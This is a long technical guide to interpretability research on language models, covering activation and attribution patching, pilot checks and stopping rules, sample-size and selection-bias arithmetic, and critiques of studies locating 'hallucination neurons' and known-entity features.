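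Averaging over more prompts does not remove the error in attribution patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the method tended to misjudge each component in the same direction on different prompts, and that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. To correct this consistent error, they patched components exactly on a few prompts, calculated each one's average error, and added it to the estimates for new prompts. In tests on attention heads in Qwen models, this cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%.

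On a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues patched a small sample of components exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the overall error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the top-ranked components exactly. They project that the correction across prompts would make up for its own computing time within a few thousand prompts. For a study of a few hundred errors, it may be better to patch the leading candidates exactly.

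If the model is almost certain of a wrong answer, that answer's probability hardly responds to small changes, so its gradient is close to zero everywhere. Using the logit difference instead avoids this cause of near-zero gradients.

### Signs of a poor choice

| Choice | What can go wrong | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level | Too weak | The answer survives the noise, and indirect effects are small everywhere |
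| Type of corruption | Noise disrupts normal processing | The peak shrinks or moves when swapped words replace the noise |
| Words to corrupt | The prompts don't differ in the relevant information | Another choice of words reveals a different set of components |
| Direction of the patch | The study tests only sufficiency or only necessity | A strong site disappears when the patch runs the other way |
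| Probability | The right answer starts near zero | No component seems to suppress the right answer |
| Logit difference | The patch only weakens the wrong answer | The score improves but the right answer hardly becomes more likely |
| Normalised recovery | The total effect is close to zero | Some values are far above 100% or far below 0%, and the mean is far from the median |
| Window of layers | Too wide | The peak is a plateau about as wide as the window |
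| Whole attention layer | Heads cancel one another | The layer has no effect but some of its heads do |
| Single sites | Other sites compensate, or the answer needs several together | Joint effects are much larger than the sum of the separate ones |
| Attribution patching | The effect is far from linear | Exact patches differ greatly from the estimates, or random subsets of low-ranked sites have large effects |

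## Running a pilot and fixing the stages of the study

With so many possible prompts, corruptions, measures and sites, some combination is likely to produce a striking heat map by chance. Dividing the study into stages, and deciding in advance what result would stop each one, reduces this risk and saves most of the computing time.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for sites that may matter, from confirmatory patching, which tests a hypothesis about them. They advise exploring with narrow variations in the prompts and confirming with a wide range of prompts. The six stages below go from exploration to confirmation. No single source gives the whole list, so the last column gives the source of each stopping rule.

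| Stage | What to do | When to stop | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment check | Run a few prompts with and without the patching code | Outputs differ by more than rounding error or contain invalid numbers | Logic of the method |
| 2. Behavioural baseline | Score all prompts without patching | Too few errors remain, or the comparison run doesn't favour the right answer | Published studies for the threshold, arithmetic for the number of errors |
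| 3. Pilot | Trace five to ten prompts from start to finish | Any of the four pilot checks fails | Published studies and logic of the method |
| 4. Coarse sweep | Patch large regions on a first set of prompts | No region has a larger effect than a random patch of the same size | Published studies |
| 5. Choice of sites | Sweep the promising regions in detail, then write down the sites and predictions | Different halves of the prompts favour different sites | Judgement |
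| 6. Confirmation | Test those sites on unseen prompts | The planned number of prompts is complete, whatever the result | Published studies for the separate prompts, arithmetic for their number |

### The environment and the baseline

The environment check should look for invalid numbers as well as error messages. Marín found that patching code could clash with a library's own code for saving activations and produce invalid numbers without any warning. Some averaging functions skip invalid numbers, so the problem may not show up in the final results.

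A baseline threshold is only useful if the researcher is willing to stop when the model misses it. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) planned to find the attention heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses to copy a value from earlier in a sequence. The plan required the model to choose the right value from three candidates at least 95% of the time. It reached 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped the run before looking at any attention or intervention results. A second version used only prompts on which the model chose correctly by a clear margin, and 2,612 of 3,072 new prompts (85%) qualified. Selecting prompts this way guarantees a good baseline but limits the conclusions to prompts that the model already handles well.

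Passing a baseline test doesn't mean that patching will find a site. To pass in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), a task needed at least 70% accuracy and 20 stable prompt pairs out of 30. The task with the better baseline (95.8% and 29 pairs) had no region that met the patching criterion, while the other (79.6% and 22 pairs) had two layers that did.

### Four checks for the pilot

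1. **Patching an activation with itself changes nothing.** Save an activation and put it back into the same run. If the output changes by more than rounding error, the code is altering something else. Code that never applies the patch will also pass, so the next check is needed as well.
2. **Patching a whole layer reproduces the source run.** After any one layer, replace the residual stream at every token position with its values from the run that supplies the activations. As with prompts that differ only in their last token, the output must then match the source run at every layer, including the first.
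3. **Token positions align.** Print both prompts side by side, one token per row, and check that each patch connects corresponding words. The whole-layer check can't detect misaligned words because it replaces every position. Noise avoids the problem because both runs use the same tokens.
4. **The total effect is large enough to divide up.** Calculate it for each prompt with the same measure that the patching will use, and check its sign. To detect a site responsible for 10% of the total effect, the total should be at least ten times the typical change from a random patch. This follows from arithmetic, not from a published standard.

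*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a simpler version of the second check. In Mamba-130M, patching the output of the last layer at the position that produces the answer must give a recovery of exactly 1, and it did. A high recovery there shows that the code works but is not evidence that the last layer is important.

The second check needs adjusting for models whose later layers reuse the keys and values (the vectors that attention reads at each position) from earlier layers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last 18 of 42 layers in Gemma-4-E4B-it do this. Patching any position except the last therefore has no effect from layer 23 onward. A whole-layer patch there will not reproduce the source run unless the researcher also replaces the reused keys and values.

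### A small pilot from Galway

*Hijacking Hallucination* (Anayo-Ezikeoha, 2026) describes a student pilot at the University of Galway that shows how these checks work in practice. After fixing a package conflict, Anayo-Ezikeoha ran GPT-2 Medium on the first 50 questions of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. The model gave a wrong answer the highest score on 39 of them (78%). Such a baseline needs comparing with chance, since random choice among five options would be wrong 80% of the time.

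For the first trace, the clean prompt asked whether there is a distinction between left-brained and right-brained thinkers. The corrupted prompt asked whether there is a strong scientific consensus that people are one or the other. The measure was the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes".

The clean prompt had 22 tokens and the corrupted one had 27. The first sweep counted positions from the start, so it patched between unrelated words and gave uninterpretable results. Anayo-Ezikeoha then counted from the end and patched only the last five tokens, which were the same in both prompts. This fixed the alignment but left most of the question untested. Two prompts of equal length would have avoided the problem.

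After the correction, recovery at the final token rose to nearly 1 in the last layers, as it should for any pair of prompts.

The total effect was a more serious problem. Anayo-Ezikeoha had chosen the question because the model scored the full wrong answer 39.86 higher than the full correct one, in summed log-probability. But the wrong sentence repeats much of the question, which probably made it easier to predict. On the single-token measure, the total effect (clean prompt minus corrupted prompt) was small and negative, at −0.569. The model therefore favoured "No" less on the clean prompt, which was supposed to be the truthful one, than on the corrupted prompt, so a recovery of 1 moved it towards the wrong answer.

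A question about Mother Teresa had a full-answer gap of 20.00 but a single-token gap of only −0.056. Recovery values for individual heads on this question exceeded 2.7 in magnitude, which is only about 0.15 logits. The best head for the left-brain question had a recovery of just 0.336 but a slightly larger effect, about 0.19 logits.

Anayo-Ezikeoha patched all 384 heads on five prompts, then compared pairs of prompts by how many of their 15 strongest heads they shared and by the rank correlation across all heads.

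| Prompts compared | Shared heads in the top 15 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-brained thinkers and Mother Teresa | 5 | 0.04 |
| Left-brained thinkers and a psychopath test | 3 | −0.03 |
| Mother Teresa and the psychopath test | 7 | 0.39 |
| Hysterectomy and Mother Teresa | 3 | −0.31 |
| Hysterectomy and the psychopath test | 6 | −0.37 |

The fifth prompt, "Are you conscious?", had correlations near zero with all the others. No head was in the top 15 for every prompt. Two random lists of 15 would share about 0.6 heads on average (15 × 15 / 384), so the overlap is greater than chance. However, the only clear positive correlation involves the Mother Teresa prompt, whose recovery values Anayo-Ezikeoha considers unreliable.

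Anayo-Ezikeoha attributes the negative correlations to a total effect near zero on the hysterectomy prompt. However, recovery divides every head's effect on a prompt by that prompt's total effect, which preserves the order of the heads if the total is positive and reverses it if the total is negative. The hysterectomy prompt shares six strong heads with the psychopath test, so these heads may act in the same direction on both, and the correlation may be negative because the total effects have opposite signs. Comparing the effects in logits, without dividing, would test this.

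Under the fourth check, this pilot should have stopped once the total effects were known, before the sweep over heads. The pilot used few resources and exposed problems that a larger run would have repeated on every prompt.

### What a full sweep costs

Consider a 48-layer model and a ten-token prompt, with three types of component (residual stream, attention and MLP) and ten noise draws:

48 × 10 × 3 × 10 = 14,400 patched runs per prompt

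At 14,400 runs per prompt, 1,000 prompts require 14.4 million runs, which would take 40 hours at 100 runs per second. The pilot should measure the actual speed. The plan below uses 100 of these prompts to choose sites and the other 900 to test those sites.

| Sweep | Sites per prompt | Noise draws | Prompts | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 48 layers × 10 tokens × 3 types = 1,440 | 10 | 1,000 | 14,400,000 |
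| Coarse | 12 layers × 3 tokens × residual stream only = 36 | 2 | 100 | 7,200 |
| Detailed | 2 regions × 8 layers × 3 types = 48 | 10 | 100 | 48,000 |
| Confirmation | 2 chosen sites + 2 control sites = 4 | 10 | 900 | 36,000 |

The last three rows add up to 91,200 runs, about 158 times fewer than the full sweep. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published recommendation. Testing every fourth layer is reasonable for the residual stream, which accumulates information gradually, but it could miss a single important MLP. Testing only three positions could also miss a fact that depends on another token, so a few prompts should still get a full sweep.

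Tracing takes much more compute when answers are long. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches three component types at every layer for 215 cases in four sizes of model. A model with 36 layers therefore needs 23,220 patched runs, each of which can generate up to 4,096 tokens.

To narrow the candidates, Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by attention, removed the top 32 one at a time, and selected eight to test together on 256 new prompts. The first ranking could miss important heads, because attention alone doesn't show that a head affects the output.

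Testing heads only one at a time can also end a study too early. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B chooses a rhyme for the next line of a poem. No single head had a measurable effect at the line break, and patching the three that attended most to the rhyming word did almost nothing. Patching the top five together produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. If a layer has a clear effect but no single head does, the next step should be to patch several heads together.

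### How many prompts to use

Akarlar's best correction rate, 33% from 24 trials, had a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 53%. The number of independent trials needed for a margin of error m around a rate p is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a rate of 33%, this gives about 340 trials for a margin of 5 percentage points and 85 for a margin of 10.

A study comparing a patch with a control needs about 60 independent trials in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing rates of 33.3% and 12.5% at the usual 5% significance level. If the true difference is half as large, it needs about 210 in each group. Planning for 210 is safer because the best result in a pilot usually overstates the effect.

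Repeated trials on one prompt are not independent. Ma and Rui drew 20 samples for each of five prompt pairs and found that patching the residual stream at the best layer changed the rhyme in 63% of cases. They resampled whole pairs to calculate an interval of 48% to 78%, whereas treating all 100 samples as independent would have given about 53% to 72%. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so more samples from the same pairs would barely have narrowed the interval.

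The same applies to noise draws. With n prompts and d draws per prompt, the variance of the average effect is

(V_prompt + V_noise / d) / n

where V_prompt is the variance between prompts and V_noise is the variance between draws for one prompt. If both are 1, ten prompts with ten draws each have a standard error of 0.33, while 100 prompts with one draw each have a standard error of 0.14 for the same number of patched runs. More prompts are therefore usually a better use of computing time than more draws.

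### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Suppose that none of a model's 48 layers has any effect, and that each measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest measurement will average about 4.5 points. Reporting that layer's effect from the same data would present random error as a real effect. Neighbouring layers usually have correlated errors, which reduces this bias, but searching over positions and components as well as layers increases it.

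The problem remains when some layers do have real effects. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the expected overstatement for the best of K candidates. Leaving out errors shared by all candidates, it is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal values. For 48 layers, κ is about 2.2. If σ is 4 points and half the variance is noise, the best layer appears to be 8.9 points above average, but about 4.5 of those points are noise.

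Choosing the site on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another removes this bias. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that each set is then smaller, so the interval is wider and the chosen candidate may not be the best one. Swapping the two sets and averaging the results uses the data more efficiently. In a tracing study, however, the two sets may yield different layers, and the average would then describe the selection method instead of a particular site.

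### Confirmation on unseen prompts

The study of help-seeking by You and colleagues used separate questions. Language models chose between answering a multiple-choice question and consulting an expert, sometimes at a cost. The researchers included a model only if it asked for help between 5% and 95% of the time when help was free, which left room for the rate to rise or fall.

They then patched the residual stream in three models between two versions of the same question, for example with and without a cost. The coarse scan covered eight layers at three token positions and used 128 calibration questions. From it, they fixed one layer at each of two positions for each model before testing these choices on 512 questions from a different dataset, with both the original wording and a new one.

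The controls were patching an activation with itself and adding a random change of the same size. A comparison succeeded only if patches in both directions moved the decision as the calibration questions had predicted and both effects remained significant after correction for 72 tests. Of the 36 comparisons, 18 succeeded.

So half the comparisons failed at sites that had looked promising in the scan. Those sites may still have had an effect, because the standard was strict and the dataset had changed. Testing first on new questions from the original dataset, and then on another dataset, would help show whether sites failed because they had been selected by chance or because their effects didn't generalise. The same design suits a study of factual errors, even though help-seeking differs from factual recall.

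*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) shows how much an effect can shrink on new cases. The researchers studied wrong plus and minus signs in mathematical answers, choosing layers on 1,000 cases and testing them on 2,253 others. For calculus errors in Gemma-3-27B, disabling the chosen MLPs reduced the wrong sign's lead by 2.86 logits on the cases used to choose them, but by only 0.91 on the test cases. For the chosen attention heads, the reduction fell from 1.64 to 0.80.

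Selection probably explains only part of this. Among new cases where the wrong sign started at least 2 logits ahead, disabling the MLPs reduced that lead by 1.73, so the second set seems to have contained more cases with little lead to remove. Some of the paper's tables pool the two sets. Because the first set helped choose the layers, the pooled figures can still overstate the effects, and the results for new cases alone are better evidence.

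These studies used 69% to 80% of their data for testing. Such a split makes sense when a rough ranking is enough to choose sites but the final estimate needs a narrow interval.

### A dated plan

Before the test, the researcher should write a plan that states the sites, the measure, the corruption, the exclusions, the number of prompts and the result that would count as success. For example, success might require that patching a site corrects at least 10 percentage points more errors than a random patch, with a 95% interval for the difference above zero. Without a plan, the researcher could try several analyses on the test set and report the best one, even if the pilot used separate prompts.

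Jha (2026) used such a rule in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, which tested whether a language model repairs faulty code better when it edits the lines that failing tests point to. The rule required this method to beat rewriting the program from scratch, and to beat editing random lines by at least 5 percentage points. The method beat random edits by 3.2 points but lost to rewriting. Without the rule, Jha could have presented the 3.2-point gain over random edits as a success.

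Jha calls the rule "pre-specified" rather than preregistered because no outside service had registered it. Erramilli says a private commit (a saved version of the project files) is a record of when data became available, not independent preregistration. A commit's date comes from the researcher's own computer, so a copy on a public registry is stronger evidence.

Code can help enforce the plan. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a split of 2,116 items into 202 for development, 298 for a mechanical check and 1,616 for the test. The software requires an explicit command to run the test, blocks reruns of a completed random seed, and prevents further test runs after three seeds.

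Plans sometimes need to change. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a rule for choosing layers worked on a small model but selected only layer 62 of 64 in a larger one, which would have made the planned comparison impossible. Before testing the larger model, the researchers wrote a new rule using only development data, and they kept the original file. The amendment is credible because the test results could not have influenced it.

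A trial run of the whole analysis can reveal problems before the plan is fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its planned threshold rejected 52.3% of the analyses, and that the rejection rate varied widely between measures. A six-case trial had already shown this variation, so the researchers disclosed it before fixing the plan.

The final paper should show which results came from the plan. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as pre-registered, exploratory, post hoc or a pilot. It lists one planned result as unclear because a gain of 6.4 points fell short of the required 8.25, and another as impossible to score because its sanity check failed.

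## Testing whether a located component is responsible

A site that passes a planned test on unseen prompts has a repeatable effect, but it may not be the cause of the errors. Calling a component responsible for an error can mean four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The component predicts errors | Use its activity to separate wrong answers from right ones on new questions | Random components do as well |
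| It affects errors | Change its activity and count the errors | Changing random components has the same effect |
| It is the only such component | Remove it and repeat the search | The search finds others that work equally well |
| It is the right place to repair | Apply the same repair there and elsewhere | The repair works as well elsewhere |

Showing that a neuron predicts errors, or that editing a layer corrects them, can be weak evidence that the component caused them. The neuron may only be responding to the errors, and the layer may have been working normally before the edit.

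### Neurons that predict errors

Gao and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is wrong. They call these H-Neurons. A neuron here is one entry of the MLP's inner vector z, which an output matrix converts into the MLP's output h. If w_j is the column of that matrix belonging to neuron j, the neuron's contribution at one token is

CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h‖

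This is the length of the neuron's own output divided by the length of the whole MLP's output. The method has four steps.

1. Start with the TriviaQA questions that the model always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly.
2. Have GPT-4o mark the words that state the answer, such as "Seattle" in "It is in Seattle". Average each neuron's contribution over those tokens, and separately over the rest of the response.
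3. Train a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct responses. An L1 penalty on the total size of the weights sets most of them to zero.
4. Keep the neurons with positive weights, whose contribution raises the predicted chance of an error.

Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the paper's description rather than its label formula. The formula assigns 1 to correct answers, so positive weights would mark neurons associated with correct answers.

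The tests used single sampled answers, half right and half wrong. On TriviaQA, classifiers using the selected neurons were 70.1% to 83.6% accurate across six models, compared with 56.1% to 68.4% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons also did better on NQ-Open, a set of web search questions, and on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. The one exception was on questions about invented things, where the Llama-3.1-8B classifier scored 43.1%, below both chance and the 50.6% for random neurons. The paper nevertheless describes the advantage as holding in every setting.

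Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. With a separate classifier for each dataset, the AUROC for Gemma was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. For MedGemma, it was 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612 on the same datasets.

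They conclude that detection on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceeds the original result, but they compare two different measures. Their gap of 0.311 on TriviaQA is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gap of 0.149 is the accuracy of the selected neurons minus the accuracy of random ones. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, although the figures match Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-4B, the same model they used. A fairer comparison would use accuracy in both studies, for classifiers trained only on TriviaQA.

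| Test questions | Accuracy, Gao and colleagues | Balanced accuracy, Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so it is comparable with accuracy on a test set split evenly between the two. The replication did better on one dataset and worse on two, so it confirms that a few neurons can predict errors, but not that they do so better than first reported. Its classifiers may also have scored higher because it counted refusals as wrong answers, and refusals are probably easier to detect than confident errors.

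### Why prediction may not transfer

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six domains and tested each one in all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in the other domains. They conclude that a different set of neurons is associated with hallucination in each domain.

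However, only the general-knowledge set, TriviaQA, contained open questions about facts. In the others, the model had to choose a legal holding or a science answer, classify the sentiment of financial news, judge whether an action was wrong, or detect a vulnerability in code. A wrong choice in these tasks need not involve recalling a fact.

A fixed set of answers also makes it possible to predict errors from the answer word alone. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to most of the code questions it gets wrong. A neuron that responds to "yes" will then predict errors in code. If the model's mistakes on moral questions are mostly "no", the same neuron will predict correct answers there. This could explain some results far below chance, such as an AUROC of 0.210 when a classifier trained on code was applied to moral questions in Nemotron-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute these results to opposing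 mechanisms in the two domains. Comparing errors with the same output word would help distinguish the two explanations.

Classifiers transferred better between sets of open factual questions. In Cavus and colleagues' study, all six transfers among TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open had an AUROC above chance, from 0.626 to 0.868. A classifier trained on one set of factual questions can therefore be useful on another, but it may not work on a different kind of task.

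The timing of the measurements also limits what prediction can show about causes. Gao and colleagues measured activity at the answer tokens. The model has already chosen the first answer token by the time it processes it, so the neurons may be responding to a wrong answer that they did not produce. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* supports this concern. It uses attention knockout and token patching to distinguish cues that depend on information flowing from the question to the answer and cues that come from the generated answer alone. A study of causes should measure activity before the first answer token.

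### Changing the neurons

Gao and colleagues tested the neurons' influence by multiplying their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3, where 0 turns the neurons off and 1 leaves them unchanged. The researchers measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed a misleading text, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, or complied with a harmful request.

All four behaviours generally became more common as α increased, though not steadily in every model. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the answer is false or unsafe.

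None of these tests measured how often a model answers plain factual questions incorrectly, so they don't show that the neurons cause ordinary factual errors. The paper also doesn't report a test in which random neurons were scaled, so it is unclear how much of the change would result from disturbing any similar group of neurons.

Factual accuracy influenced which neurons were selected. The researchers set the strength of the L1 penalty to maximise the sum of detection accuracy and the model's TriviaQA accuracy when the selected neurons were suppressed. This favoured sets whose suppression did little harm, so a later finding that suppression preserves TriviaQA accuracy would partly result from the selection.

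Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty and tested factual accuracy directly, on 500 questions with five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Neurons suppressed | Unchanged | Neurons doubled | Random neurons in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The paper interprets the results as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect, since accuracy with and without suppression differed significantly in both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026). But if the neurons caused errors, suppressing them should have made the models more accurate, and it made both less accurate. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy.

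The control results further weaken the case that the selected neurons are responsible. In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from suppressing the selected ones. The significance test compared suppression with the unchanged model, but supporting a claim about these particular neurons requires comparing them with the random ones.

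Silencing seven or nine random neurons out of 348,160 should hardly matter, so the shifts of 1.4 and 1.8 points may show how much the scores vary by chance. A change of 0.9 points is only four or five answers out of 500, so the test probably pooled the five seeds. If those seeds reused the same questions, the pooled answers were not independent, and the p-values may be too low.

Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, while the original method of Gao and colleagues scaled only those with positive weights. This difference could have diluted the effect, because neurons with negative weights are associated with correct answers and suppressing them could reduce accuracy. Testing the positive-weight and negative-weight neurons separately would show whether it did.

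Vaddi and Vaddi found almost no effect when they scaled the activity of the selected neurons in three models, using 200 questions per domain. Silencing the neurons raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activity lowered it by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons changed it by about zero. They conclude that the selected neurons are markers of hallucination but not effective places to control it.

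They also warn that suppressing neurons chosen in one domain could increase errors in another, because some classifiers performed below chance after transfer. Their own test does not support this, since suppressing neurons chosen in a different domain changed the error rate by only 0.01 points.

Neither test of factual accuracy showed that suppressing H-Neurons reduces errors. Changing a larger group of neurons might still have an effect, since each study changed only a tiny fraction of them and others may carry the same information.

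### Features for known and unknown subjects

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers look for directions in the activation vector instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a learned direction, b is a constant vector, and only a few of the strengths a are non-zero for any one x. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature or a latent.

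In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that indicate whether a model knows a subject. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted a subject as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the remaining subjects.

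They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of known subjects and of unknown ones. The difference between these two rates is the feature's separation score. To find features that were not specific to one type of subject, such as films or athletes, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers. One responded to names such as "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

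The separation could partly reflect fame, because models usually know more about famous subjects. The interventions are therefore more informative. The researchers took the autoencoders from the base model but tested the features in the chat version, which sometimes refuses to answer. They added a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at the end of the subject's name and at the tokens that close the question.

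| Change to Gemma 2 2B | Effect on 100 questions about unknown subjects |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the unknown-subject feature | Nearly 100% refusals |
| Strengthen the known-subject feature | Slightly fewer refusals |
| Stop the model from writing in the unknown-subject direction | Far fewer refusals |

In one example, the model declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the known-subject feature was strengthened. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

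The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations they changed, so their size alone could have had an effect. To check this, Ferrando and colleagues added ten random features at the same strength. The third intervention in the table avoids the problem because it removes a direction and adds nothing. It adjusts every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none can write in that direction. The resulting drop in refusals is good evidence that this direction normally affects whether the model answers.

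The features also affected the extraction step of recall. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads that extract attributes attended more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature reduced their attention even to known subjects, and strengthening the known-subject feature increased it. A trace of an error could therefore show weak extraction in the upper layers when the cause is a recognition feature in a lower layer.

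These experiments are better evidence about why a model answers or refuses than about why an answer is wrong. They mainly measured the number of refusals, using questions about subjects the model had learned little about. They did not test whether changing the features would correct "Portland" to "Seattle" for a landmark the model had learned well.

A separate search in the same study did compare right and wrong answers. It used the tokens just before the answer, so the features could not be responding to an answer already written. The best feature in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.732 and tended to be active on text about unknown or undisclosed information. The feature therefore predicts errors, but the researchers do not report intervening on it.

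### Whether other components would do as well

More than nine neurons may be relevant even when a search returns only nine, because the L1 penalty produces short lists by design. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, it tends to keep one and discard the rest.

Suppose two neurons have identical activity and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, while the L2 penalty sums their squares.

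| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The L2 penalty is lower when the neurons share the weight, but the L1 penalty is the same either way. In real data the neurons are never quite identical, so a small random difference can decide which one ends up on the list.

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for this kind of result. One compares the selected neurons with random neurons in the same layers. The other four test whether the selection is unique and stable.

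| Check | What they did | Sign of a problem | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Counted selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Resampling | Repeated the selection on five random resamples of the data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Other penalty | Compared the selection with the top neurons under an L2 penalty | Less than 50% shared | 10% | 25% | 0% |
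| Other data or model | Repeated the selection on other datasets and on MedGemma | Overlap near zero | 4 shared with BioASQ | 0 shared with NQ-Open | 1 shared with TriviaQA |

All figures in the table are for Gemma 3 4B. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were highly correlated with at least one unselected neuron. This is good evidence that the list is incomplete. But the check lacks a baseline, which matters because each neuron had almost 350,000 possible partners. If most random neurons also have a close match, the result applies to MLPs in general, not just to H-Neurons, though the selection would be just as arbitrary.

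The overlap measure in the second check is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.45 means they share about 62% of their neurons, and 0.69 means about 82%. Vaddi and Vaddi found an average overlap of 0.467 when they changed the random seed and took it as evidence of a real signal. Cavus and colleagues took similar values as a sign of instability. Both readings are reasonable, because the overlap is far too high for random selection but too low to treat any one list as definitive.

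The low overlap with the L2 ranking is not independent evidence. An L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons, so the two rankings should differ whenever the first check shows strong correlations.

No neuron was on the list for all three datasets. One neuron in layer 16 was on the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists for Gemma and on the BioASQ list for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a candidate for further work but did not test it alone.

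A more direct test of uniqueness would delete the selected neurons from the data, retrain the classifier, and measure how much its accuracy drops. Neither study reports this test. Repeating it several times would show how many separate groups can predict errors equally well. A causal version would suppress the selected neurons, then their closest correlates, and then both groups together, to check whether one group compensates for the other.

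Ferrando and colleagues focused on the best known-subject feature and the best unknown-subject feature, but they also changed attention by steering with the top three of each kind. Their evidence supports a role for these features, though it doesn't show that any one of them is necessary.

### Choosing control components

Randomly chosen components are a weak control if most of them do very little. Many MLP neurons contribute almost nothing on a given prompt, so silencing them would have almost no effect regardless of how the model produces its errors. A fair control should match the located components in every respect except their supposed role.

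| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random components from the same layers | Any change in these layers would have the effect |
| Components with similar average contributions | The effect depends only on the size of the change |
| Components that respond to the same answer words | The located group promotes a word such as "yes" and has no special link to errors |
| Close correlates of the located components | Other components carry the same information |
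| The same components on correct answers | The change harms recall in general |

Cavus and colleagues used the first of these and proposed the fourth for future work. They also acknowledge that they did not test the model's general ability, so their interventions might have damaged it more broadly.

One random group is not enough, because it could happen to have an unusually large or small effect. If the located group has a larger effect than all ten random groups, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. With 19 random groups it would be 0.05, and with 99 it would be 0.01. Each random group should contain the same number of components as the located group and be tested on the same prompts.

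The prediction should include the direction of the effect. If a component causes errors, weakening it should correct some of them and strengthening it should cause more. A model that gets worse after either change, as both models did in Cavus and colleagues' test, may simply work best with its normal activations.

### Where to edit a fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is the layer where a trace indicates it is stored. It found that traces were almost useless for choosing which layer to edit.

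Hase and colleagues used 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and recorded the largest share of the probability lost to noise that this recovered at any token position. They then tried to replace the fact with a false one by editing a single layer, repeating the test at nine depths. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had developed alongside causal tracing. ROME makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new object for the subject.

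The measure of success was how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

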